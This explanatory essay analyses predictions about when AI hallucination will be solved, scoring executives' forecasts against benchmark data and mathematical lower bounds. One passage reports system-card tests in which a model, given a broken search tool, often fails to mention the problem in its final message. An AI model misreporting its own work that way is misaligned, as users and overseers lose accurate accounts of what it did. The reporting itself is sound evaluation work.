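# Predicting how long an AI safety problem will take to solve: track records, base rates and overconfidence

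## What it means to predict when a problem will be solved

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how people can prevent it. One of its best-known problems is hallucination, in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents a false statement as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

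People who build AI systems often predict how long a safety problem will take to solve. A useful test case is the claim that hallucination will be solved within four to five years. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a vaguer version of this claim, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*.

Giving a number for when a problem will be solved makes the claim sound precise, but the number doesn't specify which systems the claim covers, which test would decide whether the problem is solved, what error rate would pass, or how likely the speaker thinks success is.

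A forecaster needs to specify which systems a prediction covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and when widely used products have it. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the same distinction applies to safety problems. A laboratory could have a model that almost never hallucinates well before free chatbots are as reliable.

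The choice of test matters at least as much. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it hasn't solved the problem. Real leaderboards have a milder form of this flaw. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems) made up of factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so a model can lower its rate by saying that it does not know. At one point in 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right.

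For example, suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 100 correctly, gets 9 wrong and abstains on the other 891. Its hallucination rate is 9 out of the 900 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 1%, but it is close to useless. Another model answers 680 correctly, gets 80 wrong and abstains on 240. Its rate is 80 out of 320, or 25%, yet most people would prefer it. A sensible test has to count abstentions as well as errors.

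Forecasters handle these gaps with resolution criteria, a written test that decides whether the predicted event has happened. For the test case, the criteria might require that by December 31, 2031, some model on public sale correctly answers at least 60% of a fresh set of factual questions without searching the web, and gives a false answer to at most one question in a thousand. The questions have to be fresh because, as Sarma and colleagues describe, test questions often leak into training data and inflate the scores. The forecast is complete once it includes a probability, such as 70%, that a model will meet the criteria.

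Those thresholds are debatable. Sarma and colleagues point out that concrete criteria set a narrower goal that is easier to meet, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier. Wording alone can change a predicted date by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

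### Three meanings of "solved"

In its weakest sense, "solved" means that hallucinations are rare enough for ordinary use. Some developers think a model can be useful without meeting even this standard. Habib, a former Google researcher whom Fortune (2024) interviewed, said of hallucination, "I don't think it has to be solved to make it useful." He reasoned that people already use imperfect tools such as search engines, which return a ranked list of links for the user to choose from.

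How rare errors must be before a problem counts as solved depends on the use. In New Delhi in 2023, a professor named Bagler told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. Altman replied that the problem would get to "a much, much better place" (Fortune, 2023). That phrase sets no threshold, so almost any improvement would make the prediction true.

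A stricter sense of "solved" requires an error rate below that of a careful human expert. Good figures for expert error are scarce, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the human baselines in AI testing often lack rigor. They report that human experts score around 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. If exam scores were the right measure, hallucination would have been nearly solved by then, but Kalai and colleagues still found it in the latest models two years later. Exam errors are a poor substitute for hallucinations because an expert at work can look things up or decline to answer, and a multiple-choice exam gives no credit for either.

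In the strictest sense, a problem is solved when the error never happens. An error rate of zero does not guarantee this if the rate is measured over the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) defines a program as meeting the standard β if the share of incorrect outputs among all its outputs so far does not stay above β by any fixed margin, however small, in the long run. A program that errs only on outputs 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers makes 1,000 errors in its first million outputs (0.1%) and about 31,600 in its first billion (0.003%). The share shrinks toward zero, so the program meets the standard for β = 0 even though it never stops making mistakes.

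"Never" also leaves open whether the model may abstain. If it may, it can avoid stating falsehoods without knowing everything, which is a much more modest goal. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that perfect knowledge of the world is probably out of reach for language models and is the wrong goal, and that a better one is a model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge and abstains when it is not confident.

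The same error rate can count as solved under one of the three meanings and unsolved under another. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers contain a hallucination. Someone who asks ten questions a day will see one about every hundred days, and may well call the problem solved. The rate is also a hundred times lower than the experts' 10% on MMLU, though that comparison may not mean much. But OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them asks one question, more than a million answers will contain a hallucination. That would be unacceptable to anyone who takes "solved" to mean that the model never hallucinates, and a hospital or a court might not accept it either.

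### Goals, forecasts and sales statements

People also give dates for different purposes. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of the OTexts forecasting textbook, says that businesses often confuse the three. A forecast predicts the future as accurately as the available information allows. A goal is what someone would like to happen, and people often set one without asking whether it is realistic. A research team can reasonably aim to fix a problem by June while believing it has a one in five chance of doing so, because the deadline keeps the work moving. Missing that deadline would not mean the team had made a bad forecast, since it never said that success was likely.

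A sales statement is meant to change what the listener buys, funds or believes. Huang told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating." The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls this plainly false, allows that he may have meant "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable," and notes that Nvidia profits when people believe that more computing power brings more revenue. A speaker's interest in a claim does not make it untrue, but the wording may reflect what persuades people more than what the speaker privately expects.

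In practice, a prediction can also serve as a goal or a way to persuade people. Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips became a target for the whole industry and then, in his words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." Sarma and colleagues use this example to show that predictions can influence what they predict, since optimistic ones attract money and talent. An executive who says "five years" may be forecasting, motivating engineers and reassuring investors at the same time.

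Only forecasts that state a probability can be tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If someone says "we will fix this by 2028" and it does not happen, an observer can record a miss but cannot tell whether the speaker was 55% sure or 99% sure, which would be very different mistakes. Sometimes the best an observer can do is guess the speaker's probability, but the result then depends on that guess.

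### Scoring a forecaster

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* explains calibration with events that a forecaster rates as 30% likely. In the long run, 30% of them should happen. Of twenty claims made at 90%, about eighteen should come true. If the claims are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets exactly eighteen right only 29% of the time, and fifteen or fewer about 4% of the time. Getting only fifteen right is therefore a reason to suspect overconfidence, though getting seventeen right is not.

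Treating predictions as independent is a large assumption. If twenty executives all predict that hallucination will end by the same year, their predictions are closer to one claim than to twenty, because they will all be right or all be wrong.

A single miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident, because even a calibrated forecaster's 90% claims fail one time in ten. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's 90% claims come true only 70% of the time. That forecaster is three times as likely to miss any given claim (30% against 10%), so a miss should triple the odds that one is dealing with the overconfident type. But each later hit divides those odds by 9/7, so four or five hits cancel the miss, and distinguishing the two types requires a longer record.

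No one can have a track record of predicting when hallucination will end, because that happens at most once. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AGI, and add that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may still do badly on distant, vague ones. A track record has to come from other predictions, and someone then has to judge how similar they were to this one.

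The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. If eighteen of twenty such forecasts come true, the average score is 0.09. If only twelve do, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time.

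The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grading system that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Squaring achieves this. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score works out as (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first part, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2, and the two 90% claims above would score 0.02 and 1.62.)

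A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have shown when rain was more likely. Those forecasts would score 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which separated likely rain from unlikely rain, scored 0.19. Similarly, a forecaster who gives every open AI safety problem the same chance of being solved could be well calibrated, but would not help anyone decide which problems to worry about.

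### Ranges and base rates

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, a builder might be 90% sure that a job will take between three and eight weeks. Overprecision is the form of overconfidence in which such ranges are too narrow and miss the true answer more often than they should. The builder is overprecise if, say, only half of their 90% intervals contain the actual time. "Four to five years" looks like a prediction interval, and a very narrow one for an unsolved research problem, but it has no stated probability and may be only an upper limit.

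The remaining terms come from a story the psychologist Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the others had all taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

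The team made its first estimates using the inside view, which works from the details of the case itself, here the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's answer used the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. The other curriculum teams were the reference class, the set of past cases a new case is compared to. The base rate of failure, or how often teams in the reference class gave up, was 40%. Kahneman was struck that Fox himself had given an optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier, without connecting it to what he knew about the other teams.

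Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke, and Fox gave his figures from memory. Forecasters can start from the base rate and then adjust for the details of a case. For hallucination, Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and that new scoring rules could reduce the problem. Someone who expects faster progress for that reason is taking the inside view, and may be right.

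The outside view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the reference class. Hallucination could be grouped with other open problems in AI safety, with dated promises from technology executives, or with large engineering projects, and each choice may give a different base rate. The evidence on the four-to-five-year claim therefore includes earlier predictions about hallucination, mathematical results, the histories of other safety problems and the odds they imply, scored forecasts of AI progress, experiments on overconfidence, and engineering deadlines. The cases most like this one are few and tend to share a single outcome, while the larger samples come from less similar work, so no one kind of evidence is enough to settle whether the claim is right.

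## Predictions that hallucination would be fixed, and the error rates since

Several people in or near the AI industry have predicted when hallucination would end, and four of the predicted dates have passed. The people who gave those four dates all ran companies that stood to gain if customers trusted AI more. That incentive justifies reading their wording closely, but it doesn't mean they were wrong.

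In New Delhi in June 2023, Sam Altman said he thought it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get hallucination to a much better place, which meant between December 2024 and June 2025. He added that by then "we won't still talk about these," which is easier to check than "much better." O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, describes the answer as optimism rather than an outright commitment. Altman, whose company sells ChatGPT, also told the audience that he probably trusted its answers less than anybody on Earth did.

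### Suleyman's prediction and the proposed bet

In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025." According to Gordon Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, replied by asking Suleyman to elaborate and point to relevant papers. Ramaswamy argued that a model's output can only be as good as its input, and that the internet is full of false claims.

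Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of language models, answered that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double the stake. Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to allow mistakes 20% of the time. He thought this far too generous for news, biography or medical information, and wrote that if the big technology companies could do no better, the law should hold them responsible for every error.

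Crovitz calls this a proposed bet and doesn't mention anyone accepting it. The offer set the only numerical threshold for any of these predictions. Unlike a post on X, a bet needs resolution criteria, because the two sides have to agree on who has won. The threshold was much weaker than the original wording. A model could meet it while getting two of every ten answers wrong, and few people would say that such a model had "largely eliminated" its errors.

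The 20% figure comes from Marcus, who wanted to bet against the claim, and it could mean 20% of everyday questions, of hard questions, or of the answers that a model chooses to give. "By 2025" is also unclear, since it could mean before 2025 began or before it ended. That one-year difference is large for a prediction made only eighteen months before 2025 began.

### Crovitz, Habib and Huang

Crovitz himself predicted at the end of 2023 that 2024 would be the year when AI models "begin to stop" making things up. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources and keeps a catalog of false claims in the news. Microsoft licenses the ratings and the catalog for its Copilot chatbot, and Crovitz offered Copilot's answers as evidence that the problem was fixable. His main argument was that AI companies have an incentive to fix it, because they want to license their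 models to businesses and governments, which insist on accurate information. He also wrote that the proposed bet gave him confidence, although two of the people in that exchange wanted to bet on the other side.

In March 2024, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called hallucination solvable but gave no date, in a question-and-answer session reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). He proposed a rule that a model must research every question before answering it. In the same session he predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. The headline, "AGI Within Five Years, AI Hallucinations are Solvable," could easily lead a reader to apply the five years to hallucination too, but neither Huang nor any of the other speakers here gave four to five years for that problem.

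The shortest deadline came a month later from Raza Habib, the former Google researcher who had said that hallucination need not be solved for a model to be useful. By then he was chief executive of Humanloop, a London startup working on more efficient training of language models. Royle (2024) reports in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that Habib answered "Within a year" when pressed at a conference on how long a solution would take.

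Unlike the others, Habib gave a technical reason for his date. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and later adjust it to give answers that people prefer. He said that before this adjustment, a model's stated confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is true, and that training on human preferences undoes this. On this view, the model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and developers only have to preserve it. This inside view was sensible and might well have convinced a reader in April 2024, but knowing a problem's cause isn't enough to predict how long it will take to fix, and Habib gave no separate reason for choosing a year.

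### From "several years away" to "no longer hallucinating"

In October 2024 Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese technology company that makes chatbots, told a Harvard Business Review conference that hallucination had "pretty much been solved" over the previous eighteen months. Slashdot quoted him as saying that a person could "basically trust the answer" from a chatbot built on a leading model.

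A month later, Huang was much less optimistic than Li. In the Hong Kong interview that Tom's Hardware reported, he said that users still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was a hallucination, and that answers "you largely trust" were several years away. In the meantime, he said, the industry had to keep increasing its computation, which requires more of the hardware Nvidia sells. ITC.ua (2024) covered the remark on November 25.

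In a CNBC interview that IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) dates to February 6, 2026, Huang said AI was "no longer hallucinating", less than fifteen months after his "several years away" estimate. The Decoder notes that shares in Meta, Amazon and Google, three of Nvidia's biggest customers, had just fallen over their plans to spend even more on AI infrastructure. Later that month, according to Mishra's *Jim Cramer Says Google's Gemini Messes Up His Location* (2026), the television host Jim Cramer described a conversation in which Huang had said AI was about 90% correct. That figure is secondhand, but if it is accurate, then in the same month that Huang said models had stopped hallucinating, he also believed that about one answer in ten was wrong.

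### The prediction that it can't be fixed

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the opposite prediction in the summer of 2023. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien. She argued that a language model only estimates which strings of words are likely, so any true text it produces is true by chance. She therefore saw a mismatch between what the technology does and what people want to use it for. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a milder claim in the same article, saying that models predict the next word and will do so inaccurately at some rate.

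Bender's main claim has no deadline, so a fix would refute it, but no number of years without one could confirm it. Bill Gates's statement from the same summer, that models could "over time" learn to tell fact from fiction, also has no deadline, so no number of years without a fix could refute it. Bender also made a narrower prediction that people can check, that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes much the same pattern three years later, with fewer obvious hallucinations and more plausible citations and confident wrong answers. The article gives no measurements of this pattern, so it supports her prediction only weakly.

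In March 2025, about a month before Habib's year ran out, a research report concluded that "factuality is far from solved." About 60% of its survey respondents doubted that anyone would solve the problem soon, according to an article reposted by Times of Ahmedabad (2025). Expert opinion was therefore closer to Bender's view than to Habib's, though doubting a quick fix is a much weaker position than ruling one out.

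### What the tests count

Error rates from 2023 and 2026 are hard to compare because people have measured different things. In 2023 NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with a sample of false news claims from its own catalog. Crovitz reports that the models repeated the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. This test measured how easily someone could get a chatbot to spread a known falsehood, which is only weak evidence of how often it stated falsehoods when answering ordinary questions.

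SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is closer to what the predictions were about. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly and the percentage it answered wrongly when it could not search the internet. If we treat the remaining questions as abstentions, we can calculate two other error rates.

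| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers attempted | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | 93% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

GPT-5 Thinking Mini has the lowest error rate of the five models across all questions because it abstained on about half of them. More than half of the answers it did give were wrong, which is no better than the older GPT-4o. o3, one of the two most accurate models in the table, got 46% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100% under Artificial Analysis' definition, used in the last column, because it never abstained.

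The measured error rate also depends on the questions. According to TechRadar's *How to reduce hallucinations in AI*, OpenAI's internal tests found hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, well below the models' SimpleQA rates. An engineer at UnlikelyAI wrote the article, which urges businesses to consider alternatives to ordinary language models, so the choice of example may not be neutral. But the article reports that both models hallucinated more than their predecessors. This matters for scoring the predictions because OpenAI released the models in April 2025, the month of Habib's deadline and two months before the end of Altman's range.

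### Errors in ordinary conversations

Error rates are far lower on questions that resemble everyday use. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* summarizes a late-2025 test in which OpenAI gave its models thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access grade the answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of individual claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses.

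Both figures describe the same answers, but a response contains several claims and counts as wrong if any one of them is. If errors were independent, a response with seven claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%, which is close to the reported figure. If errors tend to cluster in the same responses, the typical response must contain more claims than that. A company that wants to sound reliable can quote the per-claim figure, while a critic can quote the per-response one. At the per-response rate, someone who asks ten questions a day would encounter a major error about four times a week.

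The "40%" in the headline also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in 8.8% of responses, and GPT-5.2 cut that rate by about a third. But GPT-5.1 Thinking had a higher rate than its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking, which made major errors in 7.3% of responses. Compared with GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 cut the rate by about a fifth.

In a newer test, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations likely to cause hallucinations.

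That selection may also make the newer model look better than it is. If a test consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, a new model of equal quality will tend to do better on it because it makes different mistakes. The size of this effect depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

The same document has tests for false statements about the model's own work, which hardly came up in 2023. In one, the model gets a task that needs web search, but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also separates hallucinations about a model's inputs from factual ones. As models take on longer tasks, they can be wrong about more kinds of things, so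 "solving hallucination" now covers more than it did when Altman and Suleyman made their predictions.

### The trend since late 2025

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark covers only the past year, but it tests many companies' models on the same kind of question. At its launch in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, and the leading models' net scores were barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so even the best models were wrong nearly as often as they were right. In a snapshot Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026, a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%. By October 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). That version of the test is harder because the company removed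 questions that most models could already answer.

These are large improvements, though more abstention may explain some of them. Models can also improve without the rate changing. The rate was 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But on Google's own FACTS benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory and 55% fewer on questions answered with web search, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

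Both results can be true. If a model fails to answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 44 of those, its rate is 88%. If a better model fails on only 25 and gives a wrong answer to 22, its rate is still 88%, although it makes half as many errors. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, but was just as likely to give a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining. Its overall FACTS score of 68.8% was the highest of the fifteen models tested, so even the best of them fell well short of full accuracy at the end of 2025.

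The net score can be used to work out what share of all questions a model answers wrongly. In October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, led on the net score but ranked only 15th at avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

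The example criteria for the four-to-five-year claim were at least 60% of questions correct and no more than one false answer in a thousand. Gemini 4 Carbon nearly meets the first criterion, but its rate of false answers is about 46 times the limit.

In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest net score until Gemini 3 Pro appeared, answered 36% of the questions correctly and about a third wrongly. The error rate then fell from a third to 4.6% in eleven months, roughly a sevenfold drop, or a halving every four months. If that pace continued, the remaining 46-fold drop would take a little under two years, and a model would meet the criteria in 2028.

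This is the best quantitative case for optimism in the measurements so far, but it's weak. The trend is based on two models from different companies, each picked because it was near the top at the time, and the questions changed between the two measurements. The remaining errors may also be harder to remove. A model can learn to abstain when it is unsure, but that doesn't prevent the errors it makes confidently. Error rates also sometimes rise from one model to the next, as the o3 and GPT-5.1 results show.

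### Products and professional work

Improvements in the best models don't automatically reach the products that people use. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is feeding users fabricated information* reports that researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found the betting site's AI-written news timelines full of hallucinations, including references to news stories that don't exist. The finding doesn't give an error rate for AI products in general, but it shows that fabricated sources, which embarrassed lawyers who used chatbots to write briefs in 2023, still appear in products.

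Professional work also needs a stricter way of counting errors. Artificial Analysis runs a test with 120 private tasks from legal practice. In the current version, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A lawyer would probably find that reasonable, since one invented citation can discredit a whole filing even when the error rate per claim is very low.

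### Scoring the predictions

The table scores the four forecasts whose deadlines have passed and the two statements that the problem was already solved. The second column uses the speaker's own words, and the columns after it use the three meanings of "solved," from weakest to strictest.

| Speaker and deadline | In the speaker's own words | Rare enough for ordinary use | Below a careful expert's rate | Never |
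|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, December 2024 to June 2025 | "Much, much better": arguable. "Won't still talk about these": missed | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |
| Suleyman, start or end of 2025 | Depends on what the 20% counts | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |
| Crovitz, end of 2024 | "Begin to stop": probably met, but very weak | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |
| Habib, April 2025 | "Solve": missed | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |
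| Li, already solved in October 2024 | "Basically trust the answer": arguable | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |
| Huang, already solved in February 2026 | "No longer hallucinating": missed | Arguable | Probably missed | Missed |

Every leading model still hallucinates. Whether any model could reach a hallucination rate of zero is partly a mathematical question, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rate for one kind of training.

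The column on experts is less certain because none of these tests includes results for human experts under the same conditions. The main evidence is how rarely models abstained. GPT-4o answered 52% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly and abstained on only about 4%. A careful expert without reference books would surely have said "I don't know" far more often.

Whether hallucination was fixed for ordinary use is a matter of judgment. The measurement closest to the 2025 deadlines is for GPT-5 Thinking, which made a major error in 7.3% of its responses. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, slightly after Altman's and Habib's deadlines. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by then, so in one sense the errors were clearly tolerable, but people also use tools they don't trust, and many users had no way of knowing how often they were being misled.

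Altman predicted that hallucination would be in a much better place by June 2025 and that people would no longer be talking about it. The first claim is hard to judge, because there is no good baseline from 2023 and OpenAI's newest reasoning models at the time hallucinated more than their predecessors. The second was plainly wrong. Three months after the deadline, OpenAI itself was publicizing Kalai and colleagues' paper on why language models hallucinate.

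Whether Suleyman was right depends almost entirely on the test. Without an agreed test, Marcus's $25,000 bet would probably have been hard to settle. Suppose Suleyman's deadline was the end of 2025 and Marcus reported the 20% allowance correctly. Suleyman was then right on OpenAI's realistic conversations, where GPT-5.2 made major errors in only 5.8% of responses. He was wrong on SimpleQA without web search, where even GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 26% of questions incorrectly, and on AA-Omniscience, where the lowest hallucination rate was 28%. If his deadline was the start of 2025, the GPT-5 results came too late to count in his favor.

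### Why this is not a hit rate

None of the four forecasts came true if "solved" means that models never hallucinate, but a generous judge could count all four as correct if it means good enough for ordinary use. This range makes it impossible to give a single success rate for predictions about hallucination.

Even with a strict definition, four cases are too few to support the calculation. If such predictions came true half the time and were independent, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. If they came true 30% of the time, all four would fail about a quarter of the time. But these predictions weren't independent, because all four speakers were predicting the progress of the same few models over roughly the same two years. Four failures would therefore provide little more evidence than one.

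The sample is also selective. Journalists quote executives who give bold, short dates, and critics remember the predictions that failed. A researcher who privately thought in 2023 that hallucination would take ten years to fix had little reason to say so publicly, and the press would probably not have reported it. These cases therefore show that prominent people have made overoptimistic predictions about hallucination, but not how often predictions about it are wrong.

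A more important limitation for judging a four-to-five-year claim is that every expired forecast here allowed about two and a half years or less. Someone who said "four to five years" in June 2023, when Altman and Suleyman made their predictions, would have until June 2028 to be proved right. Huang's November 2024 forecast of "several years away" is also still open.

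## Mathematical limits on eliminating hallucination

Predicting when hallucination will be solved makes sense only if it can be solved. Several papers prove that language models must hallucinate, which seems to support Emily Bender's claim that the problem "isn't fixable". But each proof covers only a particular kind of model and definition of error, and most no longer apply once a model is allowed to abstain or look things up.

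### Writing text and judging text

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which has been trained to predict the next word (pretraining) but not yet adjusted to give better answers (post-training). The bound holds even when every statement in the training text is true, so correcting false statements in the data would not remove it.

Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no quiz. Half the quiz items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to say which items are valid. Any base model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are |E| possible errors, the model counts as labeling a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is:

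error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which for many kinds of fact is far smaller than the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is when generating text.

The factor of two comes from two kinds of quiz mistake. If the model labels an error as valid, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least that often. The quiz contains the error with a probability of 1/(2|E|), which is half that. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement very little probability, and a calibrated model has to assign the missing probability to other statements it rates as unlikely, nearly all of which are errors.

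### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it does no better on the quiz than a 50% error rate. The bound doubles that to 100% and subtracts |V|/|E|, which is only 2/364 because the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know." So if the source always gives a date for such people, a calibrated base model will get at least 99% of them wrong.

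The error rate then depends on how often the model needs a fact it never saw. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the facts seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has logged 1,000 sightings, 50 of them of species seen only once, should expect about 5% of future sightings to be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear only once the singleton rate, and conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts in this case.

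*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version published in Nature, gives the exact bound. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on *N* examples has an error rate no lower than the singleton rate minus 2/364 (for birthdays), minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, minus δ. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million. The "at least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

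The paper's supplement describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and errs only on unseen ones. The result therefore doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong. This model's error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the lower bound much. The supplement also explains why better learning methods don't help. Training provides no information about the unseen answers, so they might as well be drawn at random after training ends.

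Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler bound for models that write without a prompt and cannot abstain. One example is posts about who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunch posts it writes.

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala explicitly warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, must therefore have other causes, such as a model's poor memory for titles, and developers may be able to remove those causes.

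*Innovation* (2026) shows that the earlier bound depends on an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. Without that assumption, the bound weakens as the training text grows, and beyond a certain size it rules nothing out. The paper also derives new lower bounds to complement the old ones.

### What the statistical bound assumes

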